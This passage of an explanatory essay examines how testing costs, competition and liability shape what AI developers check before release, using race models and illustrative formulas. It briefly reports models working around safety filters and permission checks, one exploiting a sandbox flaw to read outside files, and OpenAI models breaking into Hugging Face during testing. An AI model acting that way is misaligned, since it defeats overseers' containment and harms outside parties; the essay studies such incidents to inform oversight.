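# How the cost of safety checks shapes what AI developers test before deployment

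## What it takes to check an AI model, and who decides how much

AI assurance means establishing justified confidence that an AI system is safe enough for a given use. Developers of general-purpose AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this by testing a model before release, reviewing the results, inspecting their own safeguards and monitoring the model's behavior once people use it. Much of this is voluntary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, only a few legal regimes have begun to require parts of it. What a developer checks therefore depends partly on how much computing power and specialist time the tests take, and on whether they delay a release while rival companies release their own models.

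The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) says in its *Glossary of Terms* that good assurance practices provide "justified confidence", a phrase from software standards. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2025), from the US research organisation MITRE, treats assurance as a process of finding and managing risk across a system's whole life. Under NTIA's wording, a developer could have enough assurance on release day and stop spending, whereas MITRE's definition means spending continues for as long as anyone uses the system.

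### The vocabulary

An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave, such as a set of virology questions scored against the answers of human experts. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the word more broadly and includes audits. Verification means checking that a stated property or commitment holds, by proof, inspection or audit. For example, an outside auditor might read a developer's access logs to verify its claim that only authorised staff can copy a model.

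Elicitation is the effort, in prompts, tools and computing, that testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. Without it, a model can fail at tasks that a determined attacker would soon get it to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the US company announced in April 2026, describes how testers studied where the model failed on biology tasks and rewrote their prompts to get past the failures. (A system card is the document in which a developer publishes its test results.) How much effort is enough depends on the attacker. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) says that limited elicitation may be enough where the worry is an unsophisticated attacker, but that under the most demanding standard testers should ideally continue until no known technique would predictably bring a large improvement. That standard sets no budget, and each newly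 published technique can mean more testing.

In red-teaming, people or models attack a system to find its failures. Anthropic, for instance, asked specialists in chemical and biological defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with a model's help and to score that help from 0 to 4. An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task by comparing them with people who don't have the model. Some participants might write a laboratory protocol for a virus with the model and others without it, and experts would then compare the protocols.

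Testers also have to choose which version of a model to test. One option is a snapshot, a version saved at a particular point in training. A developer might save one halfway through, for example, so that biologists can start testing it. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. These are useful because when a model refuses a request, testers can't see whether it could have carried it out.

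A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a threshold is reached. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The thresholds are usually capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. A model reaches Anthropic's "CB-1" threshold, for example, if it can significantly help people with roughly an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Ruling out a threshold means showing with adequate evidence that a model has not reached it. A developer that cannot do this may still release the model with additional safeguards, as several companies did in 2025 because they could not exclude the possibility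 that their models would help novices develop such weapons.

### One model from training to release

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data over weeks or months. Post-training then refines its behaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate at this stage between adjusting the model and testing it until the results meet their specification, so checking starts well before the model is finished. Anthropic's own staff ran automated evaluations on several snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and monitored the model's behaviour during training. Nobody outside the company had a regular part in deciding whether training should continue, though Anthropic notes that its risk assessments also inform that decision.

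The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use a model before or without public release. Early results had suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, and Anthropic for the first time set aside 24 hours to review a model's alignment (whether it would act as its developer intends) before giving an early version to staff at large. The review was meant only to provide assurance that the model would not damage the company's internal infrastructure. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

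Using a model internally is risky, but it also produces evidence, since staff report odd behaviour and automated monitors search the records. Anthropic writes that it found some problems in its safety processes only after using a model internally. Its later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases, found through monitoring, in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Behaviour that rare takes a great deal of use to find, and a short review would probably have missed it. Outsiders see little of a model's internal use, and ordinarily only the developer can hold a model back from it.

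The slower checks come before release and involve external evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test its models. For Mythos Preview, these evaluators included government bodies, and they examined the model for dangers including cyberattack and loss of control. Anthropic's subject specialists then wrote up the evidence, colleagues commented, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination of risk. The company considered the external results but made the decision itself. Anthropic gave the model only to a limited number of partner organisations, for defensive security work. Its managers made this decision, the most restrictive in the sequence, at their own discretion. The company states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it.

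*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that third parties verify developers' safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information. It sets out four levels of rigour, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. OpenAI moved slightly in this direction in November 2026, when it announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Many safety researchers told reporters that this fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

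Governments also test models, and they can do more than advise. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models before release under agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order of 2 June 2026 also invites developers to give the government early access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. This is voluntary, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses in its summary.

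How voluntary this is in practice is disputed. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the advocacy group Center for American Progress, describes the result as licensing in all but name. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but a developer planning a launch has to consider what officials have done as well as what the order says. The White House finished a detailed testing framework in August, but it was still unpublished when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covers. In Europe, the Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August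 2026, a date that BISI's commentary *International AI Safety Report 2026* had singled out.

Checking continues after release, when a developer can study how people use the model, pay outsiders to report weaknesses, and fix the problems found. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can also restrict or withdraw it. But a developer cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, after publishing them, so nearly all the useful checking of such a model has to happen before release.

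### What checking uses up

Five things run short: computing, calendar time, expert staff, access to the model, and secure places to run tests.

Every automated evaluation uses computing power, because the model has to work through each task, often many times and on several snapshots of the model. Recent models do better when they can reason at length, so testers must set a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write on each task. A low cap saves computing power but may hide an ability that a user would find by letting the model work longer.

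Some checks also take calendar time that more chips can't shorten. Participants in an uplift trial need time to do the task, and graders need time to read what they produce. For this reason, Anthropic ran its red-teaming and uplift trials for Mythos Preview on an earlier snapshot, then used automated tests to argue that the earlier version was about as dangerous as the final one. This is a reasonable way to save time, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the automated comparison. For models that do not advance the state of the art, Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials altogether because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

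Few people have the expertise to judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen would work, and small panels can disagree sharply. When chemistry experts assessed Mythos 5.1, two rated its help as equal to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it 0, the lowest possible score. Adding experts would do more to settle such a disagreement than adding computing power. Developers also need experts to compare models against. One biological design test that Anthropic used compares the model with 57 human participants whom the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has tested since 2018.

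Giving outsiders access to a model costs the developer little money but requires it to yield some control. The safeguards on a public product may prevent an outside tester who can use only that product from ever seeing how the model behaves without them. Anthropic therefore gives external evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Auditors need further access, such as to internal records, which developers have commercial reasons to withhold. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, has urged policymakers to improve outside assurers' access after deployment as well.

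Testers need secure places to work because the tests can be dangerous or secret. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but it shows that a model good enough at hacking to need a serious test may also be good enough to escape a badly built one. Secrecy is also a problem because most testers cannot work with classified material. According to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), the June order directs the National Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure evaluation infrastructure as a separate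 research priority.

### Direct cost and cost of delay

The direct cost of a check is the value of the computing, expert time and staff hours it uses. The cost of delay is what a developer loses for each additional week before release, in sales and perhaps in customers who settle on a rival's model. One cost can be high when the other is low. A large automated test suite may be expensive but finish overnight, while a trial with a few dozen participants may be cheap but take two months.

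A slow check does not always delay anything. Suppose a check takes *d* weeks, and the developer has *w* weeks of other work to finish before release in any case. If both start today, the check postpones the release by *d* − *w* weeks, or by nothing if *w* is the larger. Its full cost is then:

direct cost + (cost of delay per week) × max(0, *d* − *w*)

If an eight-week trial starts when six weeks of other work remain, it delays the launch by two weeks. The developer can avoid the delay by starting the trial two weeks earlier on an earlier snapshot, but the model it tests will then differ from the one it releases. Similarly, giving a government early access may cost a developer almost nothing directly, but it delays the launch by up to a month if the model is otherwise ready, or not at all if engineers are still building safeguards.

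The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk, but people who accept this still draw different conclusions. Some hold that competition makes developers check too little, because each bears the burden of its own delay while others share the danger. Others think money is not the main limit, since developers cannot buy a test that nobody yet knows how to design. And some argue that it is often better to release a model, watch it closely and fix what goes wrong. They disagree about what thorough checking costs, how safety frameworks allocate it, whether competition has reduced it, whether developers can make it cheaper without missing dangers, and whether shared rules would protect those who check thoroughly.

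## The view that competition makes developers check too little

A developer pays the full cost of testing an AI model for another week, but if the test catches something dangerous, many of the people it protects will never be customers. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, and companies in any industry tend to spend too little on preventing it. People who think competition makes developers check too little argue that rivals worsen this problem, because each week of delay costs more when customers can go elsewhere in the meantime. Even a careful executive who would test for two months if every competitor did the same may settle for two weeks, and the competitors' executives may do so for the same reason.

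This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating, given what it expects of the others. Anthropic used the term in February 2026 to explain why it had rewritten its safety framework. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. The new version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry and cannot promise to do alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An outside analysis, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, calls this the company's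 main justification for the change.

Anthropic's argument is a forecast: it writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and it kept that sentence when it revised the policy in July. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) also says that it put its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in place on its own and at reasonable cost. It expects more trouble at higher levels of capability, where stopping the best-equipped hackers from stealing a model would probably take government help. The argument is also more about safeguards and pauses than about testing, and Anthropic makes it while explaining why it now promises less. Still, it shows that a leading developer lets its expectations about rivals limit its commitments.

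Staff across the industry have since made a similar argument about the speed of development as a whole. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories cite "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. A comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study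 of the views of 272 experts, predicts that market forces will push firms to release models even when they understand internally that "outsized harms are probable".

### How long it pays to test

A small calculation makes the argument more precise. Suppose that a new AI system has, with probability *p*, a serious danger that nobody has noticed. Testing uncovers such dangers gradually, so after *t* weeks the probability of an undetected danger has fallen to *p*·e^(−*kt*), where e is about 2.718 and *k* measures how effective the tests are. With *k* = 0.5, each week removes about 39% of whatever probability remains. A week of testing costs the developer *c*, which includes both the direct cost and the cost of delay. A danger that slips through costs the developer *L* in damages, lost customers and so on. The developer's total expected cost is then:

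*c*·*t* + *p*·e^(−*kt*)·*L*

The first term grows by the same amount every week, while the second shrinks by less and less. The developer should therefore keep testing until the expected loss that a little more testing would prevent only just covers its cost. That happens when *k*·*p*·*L*·e^(−*kt*) = *c*, and solving for *t* gives the cheapest testing time:

*t* = ln(*k*·*p*·*L* / *c*) / *k*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If *k*·*p*·*L* is smaller than *c*, even the first day of testing costs more than it saves, so the cheapest choice is not to test.

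The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates for a real company. Suppose a developer has no close rival, and *p* = 0.2, *k* = 0.5, *L* = $500 million and *c* = $10 million. Then *k*·*p*·*L* is $50 million, five times *c*, and the cheapest testing time is ln(5)/0.5, or about 3.2 weeks. The developer spends $32 million on testing, and the chance of an undetected danger falls from 20% to 4%.

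Suppose the danger would cost society $10 billion, including the developer's $500 million. Putting $10 billion into the formula in place of *L* gives about 9.2 weeks, after which the chance of an undetected danger is 0.2%. The extra six weeks would cost $60 million and reduce society's expected loss from $400 million to $20 million. They would be well worth the money for society, but the developer would lose money on them. This developer has no rival, so competition can't be the reason it stops early.

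If a rival appears with a similar product, each week of delay loses customers, and *c* rises to $40 million. With *L* back at $500 million, the developer now tests for about three days, which leaves a 16% chance of danger and lowers its total expected cost only from $100 million to about $98 million. If *c* were $50 million, it would not test at all.

The higher cost of delay is a weaker reason for society to cut testing than for the developer, because much of the extra $30 million a week is business that the rival gains. Even if all of it were a loss to society, the best testing time for society would still be about 6.4 weeks.

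So the developer tests for almost nine weeks less than society would want. About six of those weeks are lost because the developer ignores other people's losses, and fewer than three because of the rival. With these numbers, competition worsens an existing problem but is the smaller of the two causes. The proportions would change if the jump in *c* were bigger or the developer bore more of society's loss.

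The calculation also assumes that every week of testing delays the launch. A check that runs alongside other necessary work may not delay it, as the formula for the cost of delay showed. If only $2 million of the weekly cost is direct and engineers need six more weeks to finish the product anyway, the developer would test for the full six weeks whether a week of delay cost it $8 million or $38 million. Competition therefore matters most for checks that come last or take longest, unless it also pushes the engineers to finish sooner.

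Another assumption is that more testing finds more dangers. In the case without a rival, if *k* were below 0.1, no amount of testing would be worth its cost to the developer, and less competition would not help much.

### When rivals respond to one another

In the calculation above, a rival only increases what a developer loses by delaying. Real rivals also make choices, which depend on what they expect from each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early mathematical model of this situation in *Racing to the Precipice*. In it, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ*, set by chance, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose safety level *s*, its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

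Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. In a Nash equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own choice. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster in equilibrium is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

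They also work out what happens when teams know their own capability or everyone's. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With five equal teams, each wins one time in five, so a team that cuts safety takes less risk than it would with fewer rivals but gains just as much speed. Information about rivals also adds danger, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut its safety level to stay ahead.

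However, adding teams can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At *μ* = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team seldom beats four others.

These results depend on there being one race, one winner and one choice of safety level, and on every cut in safety adding a fixed amount of speed. If *e* is zero, meaning no team minds losing, every team chooses full safety. A company that releases a new model every few months and can make a good profit in second place has much less reason to cut safety.

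In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then working at OpenAI, accept that late entrants often do well because they can build on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that AI development may have no finishing line. They describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. In those cases, a company that moves money from safety to speed improves its own position and worsens its competitors', which gives them a reason to do the same.

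In their account, whether companies can avoid this depends on five things. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, when all gain a lot from cooperating, and when all lose a lot if nobody does. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful alone and gains little by cheating while the others cooperate. Cooperating here means keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, which companies could do while competing on everything else.

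Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show mathematically when such restraint can last without a government to enforce it. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's technology is above the threshold, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's development increases its own profits at rate *α* and reduces its rival's at a smaller rate *β*.

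The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how likely disaster is while the firms race:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. The extra profit from racing outweighs the danger even for the two firms together.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing at every stage is not. The danger is so great that a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

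In the middle range, whether firms pace or race depends on what each expects the other to do. With one set of numbers that Fudenberg and Koh use, two firms that start level would each earn about 0.40 if both pace and 0.34 if both race, in units based on their starting profits. But a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens does best to race too. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a firm that trusts its rival to keep pacing has no reason to race. Faster progress in safety research also favors pacing, because it lowers both cutoffs.

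Trust is harder to sustain when firms can hide their best models. If a firm's internal progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, it can build up a lead before its rival notices, and in the middle range pacing may then survive only if the delay is short. Armstrong and colleagues had found that more information makes a race more dangerous. The two results differ because Armstrong and colleagues let teams choose only once, so seeing a close rival can only make the leader less cautious. Fudenberg and Koh let firms keep watching and responding, so a firm tempted to sprint knows its rival will eventually sprint too. AI companies release models repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems closer to their situation, although they can see little of one another's internal work.

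Some evidence suggests that people behave in this conditional way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players in a laboratory game based their choices on their opponent's last move, and that those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. The players didn't face lawsuits or answer to safety teams, so the finding is better evidence of the temptation to develop unsafely than of what a company would do.

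Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much of the problem comes from rivalry. In the model, three labs decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable during a "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves the labs' joint interests, it takes 69 months and the chance is about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, then set the strength of the rivalry so that racing labs would choose that speed. Only the figures for the common rule are therefore results, and their accuracy depends on the accuracy of that scenario.

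Gan then removes the two causes of racing one at a time. Removing the contest for first place eliminates more than 90% of the difference in risk. When the results are averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65%. In the testing example above, by contrast, the rival was the smaller cause. Much of the disagreement comes from whose losses are counted. Gan's common rule counts only the labs' own potential losses and leaves out harm to everyone else, which was the largest item in the testing example. Gan also holds safety effort fixed, so the model is about speed and can't be used to estimate how many weeks of testing a lab would drop. It does suggest that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them, because the others slow only part of the way.

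### Whether reputation and liability are enough

The main objection to this view is that a serious accident would badly hurt the company that caused it, which could face lawsuits, lose its customers and bring harsh regulation on itself. Another comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is that developers will want to avoid an AI "Three Mile Island", after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power plant. Drug companies also race to be first, but they don't generally compete by lowering safety standards. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies pay for their failures. All three raise *L* in the testing formula.

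How much would *L* have to rise? With a rival in the market and *c* at $40 million a week, the same illustrative formula gives:

| Cost to the developer of an undetected danger (*L*) | Weeks of testing | Chance of danger left |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million or less | 0 | 20% |
| $500 million | 0.4 | 16% |
| $1 billion | 1.8 | 8% |
| $2 billion | 3.2 | 4% |
| $10 billion | 6.4 | 0.8% |
| $40 billion | 9.2 | 0.2% |

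Only the ratio of *L* to *c* matters for a given test. The rival made delay four times as expensive, so *L* must also quadruple, to $2 billion, to restore the original 3.2 weeks of testing. Each further doubling of *L* adds about 1.4 weeks. If the developer had to pay for society's entire loss of $10 billion, it would test for 6.4 weeks. To reach 9.2 weeks, it would have to expect to lose $40 billion, four times the harm done.

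Liability affects testing through the loss a developer expects, which may be far smaller than the damages a court could award. If victims could claim $10 billion but would win only one time in ten, liability would add $1 billion to *L*, raising it from $500 million to $1.5 billion. The developer would then test for about 2.6 weeks, which is much longer than three days but still less than it would have done without a rival.

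Askell and colleagues give several reasons why *L* may stay low in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex system is, so they can't reward careful developers. The victims may not be customers. And a company can't pay out more than it has, so beyond a certain point a worse catastrophe costs it nothing extra. A start-up reaches that point much sooner than a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which could lose $2 billion, or even $40 billion.

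Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that developers can still deploy too early when a catastrophe would ruin everyone, including them. Tan considers two players in a race where the winner takes nearly everything and each expects the other to go ahead. If the disaster would hurt both equally no matter who caused it, each player expects the same loss from it whether or not they deploy. Each therefore deploys as if the danger did not exist, however large it is. In this model, liability stops premature deployment only when it reaches twice the loss to one player, which is the combined loss to both.

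Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that greater danger encourages restraint. In their model, a firm that slows down can make disaster less likely, whereas Tan's player believes its rival will cause the disaster anyway. Likewise, if a developer deciding how long to test thinks a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous system, further testing won't protect it from a shared catastrophe, so it has little reason to count that catastrophe in *L*. Losses that it alone would bear, such as damages and departing customers, still count in full.

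For ordinary failures, competition can increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that buy access to an AI model from a provider and then compete for customers. An example is a travel agency whose chatbot might give bad legal advice. These companies pay for accidents themselves, so one that makes its chatbot safer has lower costs and can take business from the others. As a result, competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little, because it does not receive the full benefit of its safety work. Tsoy's analysis excludes catastrophic risks. Together with the race models, this suggests that competition is least likely to shorten checks for mistakes that customers notice and pay for, and most likely to do so for rare disasters that mainly hurt other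 people.

Companies don't always behave as the simplest race models predict, either. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks in its safety framework. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and both companies were preparing to go public. This is consistent with the testing formula, because early signs of danger raise *p*. If *p* went from 0.2 to 0.8, the developer facing a rival would again test for 3.2 weeks instead of three days. But a developer sees such signs only if it has already done enough testing to find them. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last and how robust they are would depend on market pressures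 and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

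## The view that price is not the main limit

A leading AI developer could buy many times more testing than it does with little effect on its finances. If so, cheaper tests alone would not lead it to test much more, and something else must be holding testing back. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the non-profit METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, blames outside testers' dependence on developers' goodwill. Ajeya Cotra, who helped write METR's investigation of a serious AI incident in 2026, thinks that nobody yet knows how to run some of the most important tests. An older argument, from manufacturing, is that careful checking saves a company more than it costs.

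### What a leading developer can afford

Automated tests can be cheap. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine sets of tasks for about $40,000. Harder tests cost much more. A customer asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a cybersecurity test in which models must exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the test.

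Training costs far more than either. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Even the $2 million test would add only 0.2% to that cost.

The gap looks even wider when compared with Anthropic's accounts. The company had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Fortune's report on a securities filing of 2 November. That is about $185 million a day, or $2 million roughly every sixteen minutes. The filing also lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

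Expert labour is also cheap by this standard. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. That is a little over half a year of work for one person. METR took no payment, but if a year of such work costs $500,000, which is an assumption and not a published rate, the labour was worth about $265,000. At that price, a hundred investigations of the same size would cost 0.04% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate.

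Despite its revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. But the company had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's (2026) analysis of the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic mainly blamed the loss on expensive short-term contracts for computing, which suggests that chips can be scarce even for a company with plenty of cash. A chip running an evaluation is unavailable to customers or researchers, so a safety team may have to argue for it internally however small the bill.

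The prospectus also bears on whether Anthropic may spend freely on safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so shareholders would find it hard to complain that safety spending had surprised them. But the duty to balance interests sets no minimum for safety spending, and Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

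A company like Anthropic can therefore afford to test more, but it may not consider more testing worth the money. A rich developer can decline a cheap test if it expects to learn nothing from it, or if the harm the test might prevent would fall on other people.

### Whether checking pays for itself

Factory managers have argued since the 1950s about how much inspection is worth paying for. Armand Feigenbaum, who ran quality control at General Electric, proposed that companies add up everything they spend because products are, or might be, defective. Accountants now usually divide this "cost of quality" into four categories:

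| Category | In a car factory | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Training the welders | Removing dangerous material from training data |
| Appraisal | Inspecting finished cars | Running evaluations |
| Internal failure | Rebuilding a car that fails inspection | Retraining a model that fails a test |
| External failure | Recalls, lawsuits, lost buyers | Repairing a released model, paying damages, losing customers |

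Suppose a developer spends $200 million in total: $10 million on prevention, $20 million on appraisal, $50 million on internal failures and $120 million on external failures. If doubling its spending on prevention and appraisal halved the cost of failures, the developer would spend $30 million more on checking and $85 million less on failures, and the total would fall to $145 million.

Philip Crosby, a former quality executive at the conglomerate ITT, made this the argument of his book *Quality Is Free* (1979). He thought most companies badly underestimated what failure cost them, because the expense was spread across departments and never added up. Joseph Juran, another influential writer on quality, had argued more cautiously that each further improvement costs more than the last, and that at some point a company should stop. Crosby denied that such a point existed. He told managers to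 aim for no defects at all, because he believed doing a job right the first time was always cheaper. The testing-time model in the previous section has the same shape as Juran's.

Parts of this also apply to AI. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. At the rate assumed above, that labour cost less than $30,000, and a real intruder who found the same vulnerabilities could easily have cost Anthropic more. Failures also delay developers' work. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them for safety. According to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after this and other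 incidents. Earlier and better checks might have prevented some of that delay.

The Hugging Face break-in also shows a flaw in Crosby's accounting, which includes only what the manufacturer pays. OpenAI had not released the models, so a quality manager would class the incident as an internal failure, yet the damage happened at another company. Any loss that Hugging Face has to bear itself adds nothing to OpenAI's financial case for testing.

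Crosby also defined quality as conformance to requirements, which suits a car part with a drawing and a tolerance. Developers can write down some requirements for a model, such as refusing to help make nerve agents, but no one has a complete list of what a general-purpose model must never do. Developers also usually can't fix a bad behaviour by finding the faulty part. They train the model further, and then have to check that the new training hasn't caused another problem.

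### Whether late fixes cost more

Some evidence that early checking saves money comes from software. Barry Boehm, an engineer at the aerospace company TRW, gathered figures from several large firms in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). A mistake in a large system's requirements could cost about 100 times as much to fix after delivery as during the requirements stage. For small projects, the ratio was closer to five. Boehm argued that the cost rises because later work builds on the mistake. By the time a customer finds it, engineers may have to change the design, code, tests and manuals, and then persuade every user to install the new version.

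In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2017), Menzies, Nichols, Shull and Layman looked for the same effect in 171 newer software projects, from 2006 to 2014. They compared the effort needed to resolve problems soon after they arose and in later phases, and found that late problems did not consistently or substantially take more work. The teams all followed the Team Software Process, a disciplined method with careful records and frequent reviews, which may have kept problems small. Modern tools have also made software easier to change than it was when Boehm collected his figures. The study doesn't refute those figures for the projects he had, but it does show that "100 times" doesn't hold for every project.

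AI development has examples of both patterns. If a developer discovers after months of pre-training that it should have removed something from the data, the proper repair may be to repeat much of the run, and Boehm's ratio could even be too low. If it discovers that users can get past a filter, it may be able to fix the filter on its own servers the same afternoon. Which pattern is more common in AI is an empirical question that cannot be answered from either study. Both studies also measured the effort of repair, but the main reason to find a dangerous ability early is to prevent the harm that people could do with it before it is repaired.

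Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for early checking on grounds other than repair costs. Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier, so no test of the final version could have caught it. A misaligned model might also do harm while only the developer's staff are using it. Apollo proposes bringing outside evaluators into the company during development, which raises the question of access.

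### Access that developers can withdraw

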